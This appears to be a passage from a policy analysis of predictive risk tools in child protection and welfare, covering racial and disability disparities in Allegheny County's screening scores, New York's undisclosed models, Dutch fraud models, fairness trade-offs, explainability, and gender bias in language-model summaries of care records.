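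Comparing the model's list with the supervisors' would take a lot of referrals. Suppose that in the first 1,000, both lists include three of the harmed children, the model's list alone includes three more, and the supervisors' list alone includes one. The model leads by six to four, but that lead is weak evidence because four coin tosses would split three to one or more unevenly five times in eight. With 10,000 referrals and a split of 30 to 10, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

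A comparison on paper also cannot fully correct for the effects of the visits themselves. If supervisors visit the families on their own list and prevent injuries there, their list will contain fewer injured children and look worse than it was. If the analysts count removals into care instead, the supervisors' list will look better than it was, because a visit makes a removal more likely.

A council can avoid the problem by testing how staff perform with the model. It would randomly choose which referrals show staff a score, then compare injuries among all the children in both groups, whether or not they were visited. The Colorado trial came close to this by comparing children whose scores were visible to staff with those whose scores were hidden. The test should also include a simpler alternative, since Sanders observes that more basic analysis will often do just as well. In Los Angeles,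 a third group of offices could have given the same extra supervisor attention to cases that the existing form had rated very high.

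## Unequal errors by race, poverty and disability

A ranking can produce fewer false alarms and fewer missed cases than a council's own staff while one group of families still bears most of the errors. The records used to train these models differ sharply by group. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) notes that Black children in the United States are 88% more likely than White children to face a maltreatment investigation, and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by the age of 18.

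### How a model without race can still score groups differently

Allegheny County considered using race in its screening tool but decided against it. Scores can still vary with race when it is left out, because other features can act as proxies. Suppose nine in ten families in one neighbourhood are Black, compared with one in ten in the next. If a model adds two points for living in the first, most of the families who get those points will be Black. New York City's model uses neighbourhood and the mother's age, according to Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026).

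Poverty affects scores because the data records families' use of public services. If one mother is treated for depression at a public clinic and another by a therapist she pays privately, the county's database records only the first mother's treatment, so only her score can rise as a result. Bruce Noel, who oversees Allegheny's call screeners, acknowledged this effect in an Associated Press investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center as *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). He said that because the data comes from public systems, the people his office deals with will score higher than, for example, white middle-class families.

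The most detailed figures come from an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. The two groups obtained the model's weights and records of referrals from 2010 to 2014. The ACLU's 2023 *The Devil is in the Details* reports how many referred households had at least one member with a given mark on file.

| Mark on file | Households with a Black member | Other households |
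|---|---|---|
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever eligible for certain public benefits | 97% | 80% |

These marks never expire, so a father's night in the county jail counts for as long as the model uses that feature, even if no court convicted him. A parent who enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, has a mark for benefits even if they never used the insurance. Larger households are also more likely to include someone with a mark.

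Past contact with child protection can be a proxy for race. About 13.5% of Allegheny's population is Black, but half of its referrals involve a Black child. If callers report Black families more readily than White families in the same circumstances, Black families build up longer histories and so receive higher scores. Emily Keddell, a social work researcher, analysed an early model that Vaithianathan and colleagues designed for New Zealand and concluded that it would probably have flagged more Māori families for investigation.

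Some of the difference may reflect greater danger. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty increases maltreatment. They also cite several studies in which racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income. Benefit use, like past contact, can therefore reflect both real danger and how closely public agencies watch a family.

Deleting the features that differ most by race would barely reduce the Allegheny model's accuracy, but it would also do little to narrow the racial gap in its recommendations. When the ACLU's researchers retrained the model without juvenile probation records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Removing all the "ever" features produced the same small drop. Among referrals naming five or more people, the original model recommended investigating 47.4% of households with a Black member and 30% of others, a gap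 of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever" features the gap was still 15.6 points, presumably because the remaining features carry much of the same information.

Erin Dalton, who runs the county's human services department, suggested adding private insurance data so that the tool would have more data on better-off families. This would make the two mothers with depression look more alike in the data, but only by extending the county's surveillance to the privately insured mother.

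### Three kinds of equality that can conflict

A council has to choose which errors to compare before it can say that a model makes unequal errors. Equal precision means the same share of flags is correct in each group. Equal recall means the model flags the same share of cases where the event happens in each group. Equal false-alarm rates mean it flags the same share of cases where the event does not happen in each group.

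Suppose a council ranks 1,000 families in each of two groups. The predicted event happens in 200 families in group A and 100 in group B, and the model has the same precision and recall for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families with the event | 200 | 100 |
| Families flagged | 240 | 120 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms | 120 | 60 |
| Missed cases | 80 | 40 |
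| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 6.7% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model finds the same share of cases in each. Yet a family in group A in which nothing was going to happen is more than twice as likely to get a needless flag (120 out of 800, compared with 60 out of 900). This follows from the definitions:

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × (share with the event) / (share without it)

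For group A this gives 0.6 × 1 × 0.2/0.8, or 15%, and for group B 0.6 × 1 × 0.1/0.9, or 6.7%. If precision and recall are the same for both groups, the false-alarm rates can be equal only if the event is equally common in both or the model raises no false alarms. Otherwise, better software can shrink the difference but not remove it.

The council could raise the cut-off for group A until the model flags only 53 of the 800 unaffected families, which matches group B's rate, but it would also lose some correct flags. If it lost 45 of the 120, recall in group A would fall to 37.5%, and 125 families in danger would go unflagged instead of 80. Families visited needlessly have most reason to want equal false-alarm rates, while children in danger have most reason to want equal recall. Caseworkers need equal precision for a flag to mean the same thing in both groups. The council can use statistics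 to estimate the trade-offs, but it has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

All three measures also rely on the recorded event without accounting for bias in the agency's decisions. Suppose that in half of group A's 200 cases, the agency removed a child it would have left at home had the family belonged to group B. If the 120 correct flags divide in the same way, only 60 of them identify children the agency would have removed regardless of group. Counting only those 60 as correct, the precision for group A is 25%, but an audit based on the agency's records would still report 50% for both groups and find the model fair.

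Several studies cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black and more likely to overlook abuse when the child was White. A model trained on such records could lead to too many visits to Black families and too few to White children who need them.

### How often Allegheny's tool flags Black families

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that, between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores called for a "mandatory" investigation for 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect, compared with 20.8% of White children. Supervisors could still override the scores. The Associated Press published these figures in April 2022. The ACLU's audit found a similar gap in a later version of the tool, which would have labelled 33% of households with a Black member as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households.

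Much of the racial gap in the audit appeared when the tool combined children's scores. When children were scored individually, Black and non-Black children fell into most score bands at similar rates. But the tool uses the highest score in the household, so a report about a low-scoring five-year-old can come under the high-risk rule because of a 15-year-old sibling. Household size does not fully explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households of the same size.

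These figures show who gets flagged, but they aren't enough to show who gets flagged wrongly. In the worked example, the model flags 24% of group A and 12% of group B, with equal precision and recall for both. To find out whether Allegheny's flags are less reliable for Black families, a researcher would have to compare them with later outcomes, and the outcome on record is whether the county removed the child. The ACLU found that the model was significantly worse at ranking Black people than others on one such measure, but warned against using these results to decide whether the tool is fair, because removals depend partly on the agency that uses it.

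The county did not dispute the Carnegie Mellon figures. Dalton called the research a "hypothetical scenario", because the researchers had studied what the scores alone would recommend, whereas staff make the decisions. The county also objected that the data was old. The researchers repeated the analysis on newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. The ACLU's researchers asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 but had received none by the time they published.

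### Whether the tool narrowed the gap

Dalton's objection raises the separate question of whether decisions became more or less equal once staff had the scores. Early findings disappointed the tool's supporters but did not confirm its critics' fears. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that an evaluation found no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis by the tool's own developers, which found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigation rates.

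The developers have since reported a more favourable result. The September 2022 abstract of *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) focused on referrals with the highest scores. The version published in July 2026 reports a narrower gap across all the neglect referrals on which staff had discretion. It covers 79,725 such referrals, made between January 2010 and September 2019.

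Before the county introduced the tool, staff screened in referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Part of the original gap could have reflected real differences in risk, so the researchers also calculated the score the tool would have given each earlier referral. Among referrals with the same score and similar allegations, the gap had been 6.4 points, and it shrank by 3.1 points. The largest change was among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where a gap of about 9 points shrank by 6 points.

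The racial gap in investigations of high-scoring families probably narrowed because of the rule that makes investigation the default for high scores. Before the tool, staff were more likely to investigate a high-scoring Black family than an equally high-scoring White one. The default pushed staff to investigate both, and the rate rose more for White families because it had started lower. Differences between individual call screeners also narrowed. A few of the 29 screeners whom the researchers could follow had very large racial gaps before the tool arrived.

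The gap in removals within three months of a referral fell by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Rittenhouse and colleagues used reports of abuse as a comparison group, because state law requires staff to investigate those whatever the score. This comparison makes it less likely that some other reform caused the change. But the estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. A simpler comparison without that group gave a similar and statistically stronger result.

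The overall screening gap fell sharply in 2016, when the tool was introduced, but widened again over the following years. The improvement lasted only among the highest-scoring referrals. The rebound may help explain why earlier analyses found no clear effect. It also suggests that a council copying the tool without the default might see little lasting change.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted errors, using removal within six months as the test. Their error rates are shares of all referrals in each group, so they differ from the recall and false-alarm rates defined above.

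| Per 1,000 neglect referrals | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a removal: White | 15 | 12 |
| Screened out, then a removal: Black | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, no removal: White | 370 | 356 |
| Investigated, no removal: Black | 428 | 412 |

Both kinds of error became less common in both groups, which is evidence that the gap did not narrow through neglect of one group. The researchers stress that missed cases fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children, but the absolute fall was about 3 in 1,000 for each. With the tool in use, missed cases were still more than twice as common among referrals of Black children, and needless investigations were also more common. Among the highest-scoring referrals, investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common for both groups.

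Two of the three authors built the tool, still work with the county and have interests in a company that sells data analysis. They disclose this, and the journal's reviewers will have checked the methods, but researchers with no stake in the result should repeat the analysis. Removal is also a questionable test of whether staff were right, because the county may sometimes remove children wrongly. The authors concede this, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often it happens.

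### Disability and the federal inquiry

One version of Allegheny's tool used records of whether the child or the alleged abuser had ever received public behavioural health services. The ACLU's researchers compared people whose data differed only in whether the alleged abuser had such a record, and those with the record scored between 0 and 3 points higher. Three points can move a family from 15, where staff use their discretion, to 18, where investigation is usually the default. Retraining the model without any of the behavioural health data changed its AUC by less than 0.01.

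Some of the conditions behind such records count as disabilities under US law, so a parent could face an investigation partly for seeking treatment for a disability. In October 2022, Robin Frank, a family lawyer in Pittsburgh, complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a client with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. WESA (2023) carried the Associated Press report that revealed the complaint and the department's interest in the tool. A county spokesman said officials were not aware of any complaints to the department, according to Popular Science's *The DOJ is investigating an AI tool that could be hurting families*. The county later declined to discuss the inquiry's status.

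Youth Today published an account of another couple, the Hackneys, whose eight-month-old daughter was taken into care after she arrived at hospital severely dehydrated and malnourished. They and their lawyer believe the tool may have flagged them because of their disabilities, but they cannot check because the county does not tell families their scores. The case is weak evidence about the tool, since a hospital report that serious may well have led to an investigation without any score. It does show how hard it is for parents to find out whether a disability counted against them.

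The only recent statement on the inquiry comes from an advocacy newsletter, which is not a reliable authority on a federal investigation. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the inquiry was still open and had produced no public findings in three and a half years. The department may have closed the inquiry without announcing it.

### Why Oregon stopped

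In 2018, Oregon's state child welfare agency began using a screening tool modelled on Allegheny's. It dropped the tool in 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation, according to PMC Intelligence Desk. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the agency did so out of concern that the tool could disproportionately affect Black families. Neither account includes a measurement of how the tool had changed decisions.

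California's state social services department also abandoned a planned predictive tool, partly over concerns about racial equity, after spending $195,273 developing the idea. Neither decision is evidence that the tools made disparities worse. Oregon could have checked by comparing investigation rates for families with similar histories before and after 2018, as the Allegheny researchers did. Without such a comparison, the state also cannot know whether decisions became fairer after it stopped using its tool.

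### Two Dutch cities and welfare fraud

Similar disputes in the Netherlands have centred on models that select people for welfare fraud investigations. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used one to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its training data, reconstructed how it worked, and published their findings in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*.

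The model had 315 inputs, and the city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations. The reporters found that being a woman, being a parent, being young and struggling with Dutch each raised a person's score. Ethnicity was not an input, but poor Dutch is a proxy for having come from abroad. Some inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions, so a caseworker's prejudice could enter the data. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism.

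Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults with Smart Check, which scored new welfare applications. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025 in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*. The designers limited the model to 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier applications. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. In their tests, the model still wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others.

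The designers responded by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence than others when fitting the model. Giving more weight to wrongly suspected migrants, for example, pushes the model to make fewer mistakes about people like them. Reweighting largely removed the difference in tests on past cases. The city then tried the model on real applications for about three months in 2023, three years after a Dutch court halted SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud.

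In the pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam abandoned the project later that year. The bias may have reversed because the new applicants differed from the people in the old investigations, so a correction fitted to the old cases overcorrected on the new ones. Chance may also have played a part, because a short pilot produces few confirmed errors in any one group. In either case, a model that passes a fairness test on old records still needs testing on current cases.

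### Biased scores and biased staff

Designers of these tools accept that their data is biased, but answer that staff are biased too. In *Emerging Insights*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, Vaithianathan argued that staff tend to confuse race with risk when they have no score. She said they change their decisions when the tool shows them that most Black families are low-risk. She cited the Colorado trial, but few of the families in it were Black.

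There is good evidence for the bias she describes. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. In the same research, call screeners accounted for at most 19% of that difference. The rest arose at other stages, which a score shown only to call screeners can affect only indirectly.

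In Allegheny, the scores alone and the staff alone both seem to have produced wider racial gaps than the two together. A study reported by the Associated Press calculated that the tool alone, at a similar overall rate, would have selected two-thirds of Black children and about half of the others. That gap is wider than the 10.9 points before staff had the tool and the roughly 7.6 points afterwards, though the comparison is rough because the studies define their groups differently. Critics compared current decisions with the scores alone and found that staff were reducing the tool's disparities, while the tool's developers compared current decisions with earlier ones and found that the tool was reducing the staff's.

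Whether the narrower gap is an improvement also depends on how investigations affect families. The tool reduced inequality among high-scoring referrals mainly by increasing the number of White families investigated. If a visit usually leads to help, those families gained something that Black families were already more likely to receive. If a visit is mostly frightening and intrusive, White families are worse off and Black families are hardly better off. Logan Stapleton, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, made a similar objection in 2022, saying of the tool, "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

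Joanna Redden, who studies public bodies' use of data, replied in the webinar that automated systems can speed up discrimination, and that their effects accumulate when the same families face them in hiring, benefits and health care. Shion Guha, a computer scientist, added that the choice of model is itself a source of bias, because two models built for the same purpose can behave differently. These arguments are reasons to measure a tool's effects, but they do not refute the evidence that Allegheny's default narrowed one gap.

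That evidence applies to a county whose staff had been treating Black and White families with the same score very differently. In another council where staff already investigate equally endangered families at nearly equal rates, a tool that flags a third of Black households and a fifth of others has much less human bias to correct and could easily make decisions less equal.

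## When the basis of a ranking cannot be stated

Allegheny County does not tell families their scores, but seeing them might not help families much if nobody could say what had produced them. A ranking is opaque when the people affected, the staff or the council cannot find out or state its basis. How a council should respond depends on what prevents them from doing so.

### Three obstacles and their remedies

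A council or its supplier may know the basis of a ranking but withhold it. The remedy is to disclose it, which needs no new technology.

In other cases the basis is available but too complicated to follow. Most people cannot read a model's code, and even an expert may find that it has too many parts to inspect, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out. Disclosure helps little unless someone interprets the material. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends independent experts who advise the people affected, and *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) suggests that governments and judges use experts too. A council could also choose a model with fewer parts.

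Sometimes a person can follow the whole calculation and still not recognise any reason in it. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, one of New York City's models uses the length in minutes of past calls about a child. If longer calls raised the score, an analyst could tell a mother how much they had added, but she might fairly ask what the length of a call has to do with her child's safety. The analyst could answer only that the weight matched past cases, and neither more disclosure nor more expertise would turn that into a reason. The agency would have to drop the feature, or defend the ranking as a whole by showing that it finds children in danger.

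These obstacles roughly match Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises as intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and "cognitive mismatch", a gap between how a model calculates and how people reason. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) suggests that systems able to explain their own outputs could deal with both illiteracy and mismatch. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) is more pessimistic, and suggests that machine learning raises a more urgent problem of democratic legitimacy because its opacity is hard to reduce.

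### New York's undisclosed scores

In New York City, the main obstacle is that the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates reports about children, withholds the basis of its rankings. ACS built its first two models after two children died. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) describes a model of repeat maltreatment that ACS has used since 2017 to judge whether families are ready to leave preventive services. The model uses over 260 data points, at least 21 of which record enrolments in therapy-focused services.

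The agency added a model of severe harm in 2018, and more is known about this one because The Markup obtained an internal audit through a public records request. The model uses 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, and the carer's physical and mental health. Defector also lists whether a parent was abused as a child and how the family manages its money. The agency based the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Washington dates the training data for both models to 2009 to 2017, and neither account explains the difference. The digital rights group EFF complains that outsiders do not know how many cases the agency used.

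ACS uses the scores to choose which cases get extra review. It can review only 200 or 300 a month, or 4% to 6% of its about 60,000 investigations a year. A senior specialist may then hold an "action meeting" and tell the investigators to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives or consulting the agency's lawyers.

The agency does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that the case documents her organisation receives contain no hint of such tools. Two of the 13 parents Washington interviewed knew that the agency used algorithms. The agency deliberately kept the scores from caseworkers, an official told the news outlet The Imprint when the model was new. This may stop the scores from influencing an investigator's view of a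 family. But a caseworker who telephones a child's school on a specialist's instructions then cannot tell the mother that a model led to the call.

In the audit, the agency's analysts wrote that predictions about hundreds of cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". That would be true even of a good model, because severe harm is so rare. The agency has to choose 200 or 300 cases, and the analysts found that the model had picked out past cases of severe harm more accurately than its older criteria, such as a child under one or a carer who misused drugs or alcohol. That is a reasonable basis for using the model, but the agency lacks evidence that the reviews help. Its spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, said it had not studied their effect on cases and that an experiment would not be feasible. Even without one, the agency could compare repeat reports and removals among families just above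 the cut-off with those among families just below. Severe harm itself would probably be too rare to compare.

Kaufman defended the model by saying that no predictive tool is entirely free of bias, that the agency's audits compare its performance across racial groups, and that staff make every decision about a family. Defector reports that ACS also sees no need for public oversight, because the algorithms only set priorities. This defence is much stronger for some of the six models ACS had by August 2026 than for others. One forecasts weekly caseloads by area and does not score families. Another predicts which families are likely to become homeless, so that the agency can decide who gets one of its 100 housing vouchers. A family ranked 101st on such a list may go without a home because of its rank. The severe-harm model falls between these two, because staff make the decisions but the model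 determines which families get a second look.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine two common excuses for secrecy: that people would game a system they understood, and that competitors would copy it. Both concerns can be genuine, but both can also protect an agency from scrutiny. Neither applies much in New York, where the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) built its models in-house and a mother cannot change her age to get a lower score. Disclosure could still do some harm if parents refused therapy after learning that the agency counts enrolments, but that risk is also a reason not to count them.

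Cofone and Strandburg propose first disclosing how often a system errs, in which direction and for which groups, because this information doesn't help anyone cheat. If the errors fall mainly on one group, the agency should have to disclose more or justify its refusal. ACS could publish these figures without revealing any of its model's weights.

### The same family under a checklist and a model

A council that discloses everything may still be unable to explain a score. Suppose a nursery reports that a four-year-old boy often arrives hungry. He has been referred twice in the past year, and an earlier investigation confirmed neglect. A council that uses a ten-item checklist visits every family that scores four or more.

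| Question | Points for yes | This family |
|---|---|---|
| Visible injury? | 3 | 0 |
| Child afraid to go home? | 3 | 0 |
| Child under one? | 2 | 0 |
| Violence between adults at home? | 2 | 0 |
| Carer misusing drugs or alcohol? | 2 | 0 |
| Past investigation confirmed harm? | 2 | 2 |
| Any referral in the past year? | 1 | 1 |
| Child often hungry or dirty? | 1 | 1 |
| Carer refusing contact? | 1 | 0 |
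| No other adult sees the child regularly? | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

The boy's mother can see at once that the confirmed investigation made the difference. If the investigation was about her sister, who used to live at the same address, she can say so, and the total falls to two.

Now suppose the council uses a weighted sum with 400 features, 70 of which apply to this family. In this invented example, the sum starts at −4. The confirmed investigation adds 0.8, the two referrals add 0.6, and the mother's age at her first birth adds 0.3. Of the other 67 features, 38 together add 2.1 and 29 together subtract 1.1. The total is −1.3, which the formula given earlier converts to a probability of about 21%.

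If the council told the mother about only the three largest features, it would leave out much of the explanation, because those three alone would give a probability of 9%. The rest of the 21% comes from 67 small adjustments, none worth mentioning separately, so the full answer to her question is a list of 70 items. Part of the list can still help her, because removing her sister's investigation lowers the probability to 11%. But she has to know that the investigation counts, and she would have 69 other entries to check.

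The longer model might rank families better, since the small adjustments may carry information. *The Tyranny of Data?* warns that models people can interpret may be less accurate. Evidence from child protection suggests the loss in accuracy is often small. In Allegheny, a weighted sum did as well as hundreds of branching rules in testing, and the ACLU's researchers removed whole groups of features with hardly any change in AUC. Nobody has shown that ten questions would do as well as several hundred features, but a council could find out by testing a short version on the same past cases before it accepts a long one.

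### What explanations of a score can supply

For a weighted sum, software can list exactly how much each feature moved a score away from the average family's:

contribution = weight × (this family's value − the average value)

Models with branching rules have no fixed weights, because the effect of one fact depends on others. Analysts often explain these models with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added. Suppose a model gives a typical family a 5% chance of the predicted event, 10% if the carer misuses alcohol, 7% if the family has just moved, and 20% if both are true. Alcohol misuse adds 5 percentage points if it is added first and 13 if it is added second, an average of 9. The move adds 2 or 10, an average of 6. Together they account for the full 15-point increase. Listing the two contributions separately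 is slightly misleading, because 8 of the 15 points arise only when both facts are true.

Such lists are good for finding mistakes. A social worker who saw that a confirmed investigation had raised the boy's score might notice that the investigation was his aunt's. An analyst who saw call length near the top of many lists might question whether it should be in the model. Software can also recalculate a score with one fact changed, which shows a parent how much a correction would change the score.

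These methods cannot show that a fact makes a child less safe. If the model predicts removal into care, the list shows which facts make a family resemble others whose children the agency removed. Explaining the score clearly does not correct a badly chosen target. The lists can also change for reasons unconnected with the family. Past referrals and past investigations tend to rise together, so a method such as LASSO may keep one and drop the other. Retrained on slightly different records, it might keep the other instead, and a mother would get a different explanation for a score that had hardly changed.

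Workers may get no explanation of a score even when the model is simple. The Colorado tool was a weighted sum, so its designers could have shown each feature's exact contribution beside the score, but workers saw none of this. The county's agreement with the designers also keeps the selected features undisclosed. The tool was therefore opaque mostly by choice. Grimon and Mills point out that workers could often guess why a score was high, because they knew what kinds of records went into it and could look up nearly all the information themselves.

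That seems to have been enough for the workers to use the tool well, since injury-related hospitalisations fell by 21% among children whose scores they could see. Staff can evidently benefit from an unexplained score, though the trial did not test whether explanations would have helped more. But a worker's guess gives the family nothing to check or dispute.

### Summaries that decide what staff notice

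When a language model summarises a referral, there may be no score to explain, only a selection of facts and a choice of words.

The Disclosure and Barring Service, a national body, not a council, decides whom to bar from working with children or vulnerable adults. According to its guidance, the factors it considers when it first assesses a case include whether there is evidence that the person has engaged in harmful conduct or presents a risk. In October 2026 it published a record of a tool that summarises referrals for its triage staff. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*.

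The tool extracts key information from the evidence and cites the document behind each point. One model searches the documents, another describes images and a third writes the summary. The summary appears when a caseworker first opens a referral that came through the online portal. About 16 staff handle about 1,200 cases a month, or three or four per person each working day. They still have to review the evidence, and they make every decision.

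The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. Illingworth found no published figure for its accuracy. In the record, the service lists the risk that caseworkers will rely too heavily on summaries, and proposes training, guidance, mandatory reading of the source material and quality checks. Automated checks test whether each statement follows from the passages the tool retrieved.

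Illingworth's main objection is that a summary can pass all the automated checks and still miss something important. Suppose page 43 of a file records a second complaint against a teaching assistant, and the search never retrieves that page. Every sentence in the summary would be true, and every citation would lead to the right document. A caseworker who read the whole file would catch the omission. But if the tool saves staff a lot of time, they are probably not reading every page as carefully as before.

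The service could measure this by having experienced caseworkers list the important facts in, say, 200 files before seeing the summaries, and then count how many the summaries omit. The 140 real cases might already have provided such a figure, but the service has not published one.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) provides the best evidence on omissions in social care. Rickman took descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's records and made a second version of each with only the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", for instance. He excluded texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two were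 older models included for comparison.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women in the topics it covered or the words it used, but Gemma showed many. The table gives some of Gemma's word counts from summaries of texts that were identical apart from gender.

| In Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
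| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |

The overall gap in physical health terms is only about 5%, but some individual differences could matter to a manager deciding whom to assess first. In one pair, the man was described as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", and the woman as having "subsequent health complications". Women were also more often described as coping "despite" their impairments. Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men and found only 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks. Gemma had mostly left out the women's conditions or described them vaguely.

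Rickman did not test whether staff would give the women less care, and he notes that an in-person assessment should correct some first impressions. His texts came from one area and were at most 500 words long, much shorter than a full case file. Even the newer two models are now old. The method is more lasting, because a council can repeat it on its own records with whatever model it plans to buy.

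Later studies outside social care suggest that newer models still need this test. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) covered five language models that rated the urgency of emergency hospital patients. In all five, the patient's gender affected the ratings more than random variation would explain. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, changed 19.2% of its ratings when only the stated gender changed, but did not favour men or women overall. Comparing average ratings would have missed this, even though many patients would have got a different place in the queue. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found differences by race and gender in summaries of life stories, and larger models were not reliably better.

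Google has published Gemma's billions of weights, but nobody can explain from them why the model replaced a woman's chest infection with "complications". Rickman's approach avoids this problem by measuring what a model does when one fact changes. That gives a council grounds for rejecting a model, but someone still has to compare a particular woman's summary with her file to find out whether it left something out.

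Councils under financial pressure may have fewer staff to check a tool's output. Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reports that the English county is consulting on cutting 22 full-time equivalent posts while a tool that drafts notes from meetings takes on administrative work. The council's deputy leader denied that the purpose of AI was to remove staff. If the posts are cut, some of the time the tool saves will not be available for checking its notes.

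### Whether people are owed reasons that a model cannot give

One argument is that public bodies should not use learned rankings, even accurate and fair ones, because a public body owes people reasons when it treats them differently in something that matters to them. A learned ranking supplies only weights fitted to other people's cases, which on this argument are not reasons.

The first premise has exceptions. Councils rank people by date of application, and could do so by lottery, without giving anyone a personal reason for their place. People can accept these methods because the rule is the same for everyone and takes no account of who they are. A learned ranking uses a family's health, history and sometimes neighbourhood, so it needs more justification than a queue. Reasons also matter more when more is at stake. A mother visited by social workers when nobody has reported her has much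 more cause to complain than a restaurant owner whose routine inspection comes a week early.

The second premise is only partly true. A council can have a good general reason for using a ranking, such as a fair test in which the ranking reached six of ten severely harmed children and supervisors reached four. Health services give a similar reason for inviting everyone in an age group to cancer screening. But a mother who asks why the council chose her will learn only that families with records like hers more often had a child removed. Even if that is true, she still won't know what she is supposed to have done.

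Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow for every use of the score. If the score only determines which files a supervisor reads first, the reason for a visit has to come from the file. For example, the file might show that a boy keeps arriving hungry after an earlier finding of neglect. The supervisor can state that reason, and the mother can dispute it.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, a supervisor who knows that a score is high may look for a reason to justify it, and most long files contain one. The council could reduce this risk by having supervisors write down their view before they see the score. Second, if nobody closely reads the files of families near the bottom of the list, nobody has to give a reason for leaving them alone, and a child who needed a visit may never learn that a ranking was involved. It would help to require staff who screen out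 a case to write down a reason other than its low score.

Refusing to use a ranking can also harm children. If the model in the example reaches two more severely harmed children than the supervisors do, a council that rejects it because it cannot give reasons will miss those two children. The argument therefore supports a narrower rule. A score alone should not justify intruding on a family or denying a child attention, and a council should not use a ranking at all without evidence for the general reason. New York's agency has part of that evidence, since its model did better than older criteria on past cases, but it has not shown that the extra reviews protect anyone.

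### Supervisors who cannot explain their own choices

Defenders of learned models reply that human triage is opaque too. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that we may be applying a double standard by demanding a high level of explanation from machines that people sometimes fail to meet. A supervisor who puts one family ahead of another may be unable to say how much weight she gave to the bruise, the caller's tone or the last case that went wrong. Her stated reasons may also come after the decision, as they did for the Los Angeles caseworkers who filled in the risk form after making up their minds.

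Something similar appears to happen when staff disagree with a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they rationalised their differences with the score by pointing to the tool's heavy use of history and its lack of context. These criticisms are sensible, but they may not be what led the caseworkers to their decisions.

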